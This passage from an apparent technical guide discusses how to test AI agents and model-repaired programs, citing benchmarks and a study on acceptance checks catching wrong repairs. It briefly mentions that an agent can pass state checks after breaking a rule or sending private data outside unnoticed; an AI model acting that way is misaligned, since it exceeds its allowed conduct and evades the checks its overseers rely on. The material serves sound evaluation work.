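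State checks don't cover what the agent tells its user, so the reply needs a separate check. *τ-bench* requires the reply to contain certain text, such as the amount of a refund. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass after breaking a rule, such as by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm. State checks may also fail to detect an agent sending private data to an outside address, because this may leave the monitored system unchanged.

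A language model can grade qualities that are hard to express as rules, such as whether a summary is fair or mentions missing data. But its verdict may change from one run to the next, and Pysklo and colleagues warn that it may reward style over correctness. Kraishan's model judge disagreed with a human coder in 14% of the trials they both assessed. Errors at that rate could easily obscure a six-point loss. It is safer to let ordinary software check the state and the exact figures, and use a model only for the rest. A person should then read the replies whose grades differ between the two versions.

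### Test inputs that reveal the change

A test can also pass because its inputs are too ordinary to reveal the problem. *Accepted but Wrong*, a November 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, examines what happens when a model repairs a program after an update to software the program depends on. The study uses 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. After one of these changes, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints `3` without an error. The repaired program still has to meet the original requirement, such as producing the label that another system expects.

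An acceptance check runs the repaired program on a few inputs and compares the results with the requirement. To measure how good these checks are, the researchers wrote a set of possible code fragments for each task and ran every combination. They used hidden inputs to determine which repairs were correct. The table shows how many wrong repairs each check accepted.

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs accepted |
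|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 41.0% |
| Typical inputs and one written from the release note | 6.5% |
| Typical inputs and up to three written by GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0% |
| The same, but only where Luna thought the old result still applied | 15.7% |

All four checks rejected only 1.0% of the correct repairs. Luna, a low-cost model, received the release note but not the program or the hidden inputs. It did worse when it could exclude inputs, because it often excluded the ones that revealed the change.

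The 41.0% depends on the set of possible repairs, so it is not a general failure rate for such checks. It fell to 27.8% when the researchers added more fragments, most of which failed visibly. When they added wrong repairs that matched the old results on typical inputs, an average of 16.8% of them still passed, even with the release-note input. These repairs often had a limit that was slightly off, or worked for one value affected by the change but not for others.

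The extra input also helped when models chose the repairs themselves. With typical inputs, the check accepted wrong repairs from Qwen3-8B in 98 of 456 attempts. Adding the extra input reduced this to 24, and reduced Luna's count from 22 to 7. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments, the extra input lowered the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for Luna. Luna's percentages are imprecise because it wrote only 23 wrong programs, but a stronger model's rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

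Asking the models to test their own programs was less reliable. Tests written by gpt-oss-20b often had wrong expected results and would have rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs. Chen and colleagues recommend getting the expected results by running the old program on the old version.

The study doesn't cover web APIs, and it tested repaired programs rather than agents at work, but its main lesson is easy to apply to tools. If the museum announces that objects of uncertain date now count as Roman, the developer needs a test task that includes such an object, like brooch 88, because a task about securely dated coins won't reveal the effect. The developer then has to decide whether users still want the old answer. If they do, the count saved before the update is the correct one.

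### Changes that nobody thought to simulate

If the museum doesn't write a release note, testers have to imagine the change, and tests based on imagined changes can make an agent look safer than it is. SilentGuard, for example, let far more wrong answers through on new faults that its researchers wrote after finalizing the method. A developer can get a more realistic result by asking a colleague to write some of the faults and keep them secret until the agent is finished.

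Random variation can produce test situations that nobody wrote individually. *ComplexMCP*, a benchmark with more than 300 tools, uses random seeds to create varied starting conditions that researchers can reproduce exactly. The best system completed about 55% of the tasks, while people completed more than 90%. A common mistake was assuming that the software was in a clean default state. *ResiliBench* uses probability models of tool errors to generate failures across 5,040 tasks. But random tests include only the kinds of change that their generator can produce, so a generator limited to timeouts and missing fields can't test how an agent handles a change in the way a tool classifies items.

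The remaining changes will first appear in live use. The developer can run a few tasks on the live catalogue every day and compare the answers with an independent source, such as a curator's own list. The developer can also check logs of real calls for filters and tools that the tests don't cover. When somebody notices a failure, the developer can turn a recording of the run into a new test, as in *Chronicle*. The new test protects against the same failure in future, but it can't be made until somebody has noticed the first one.
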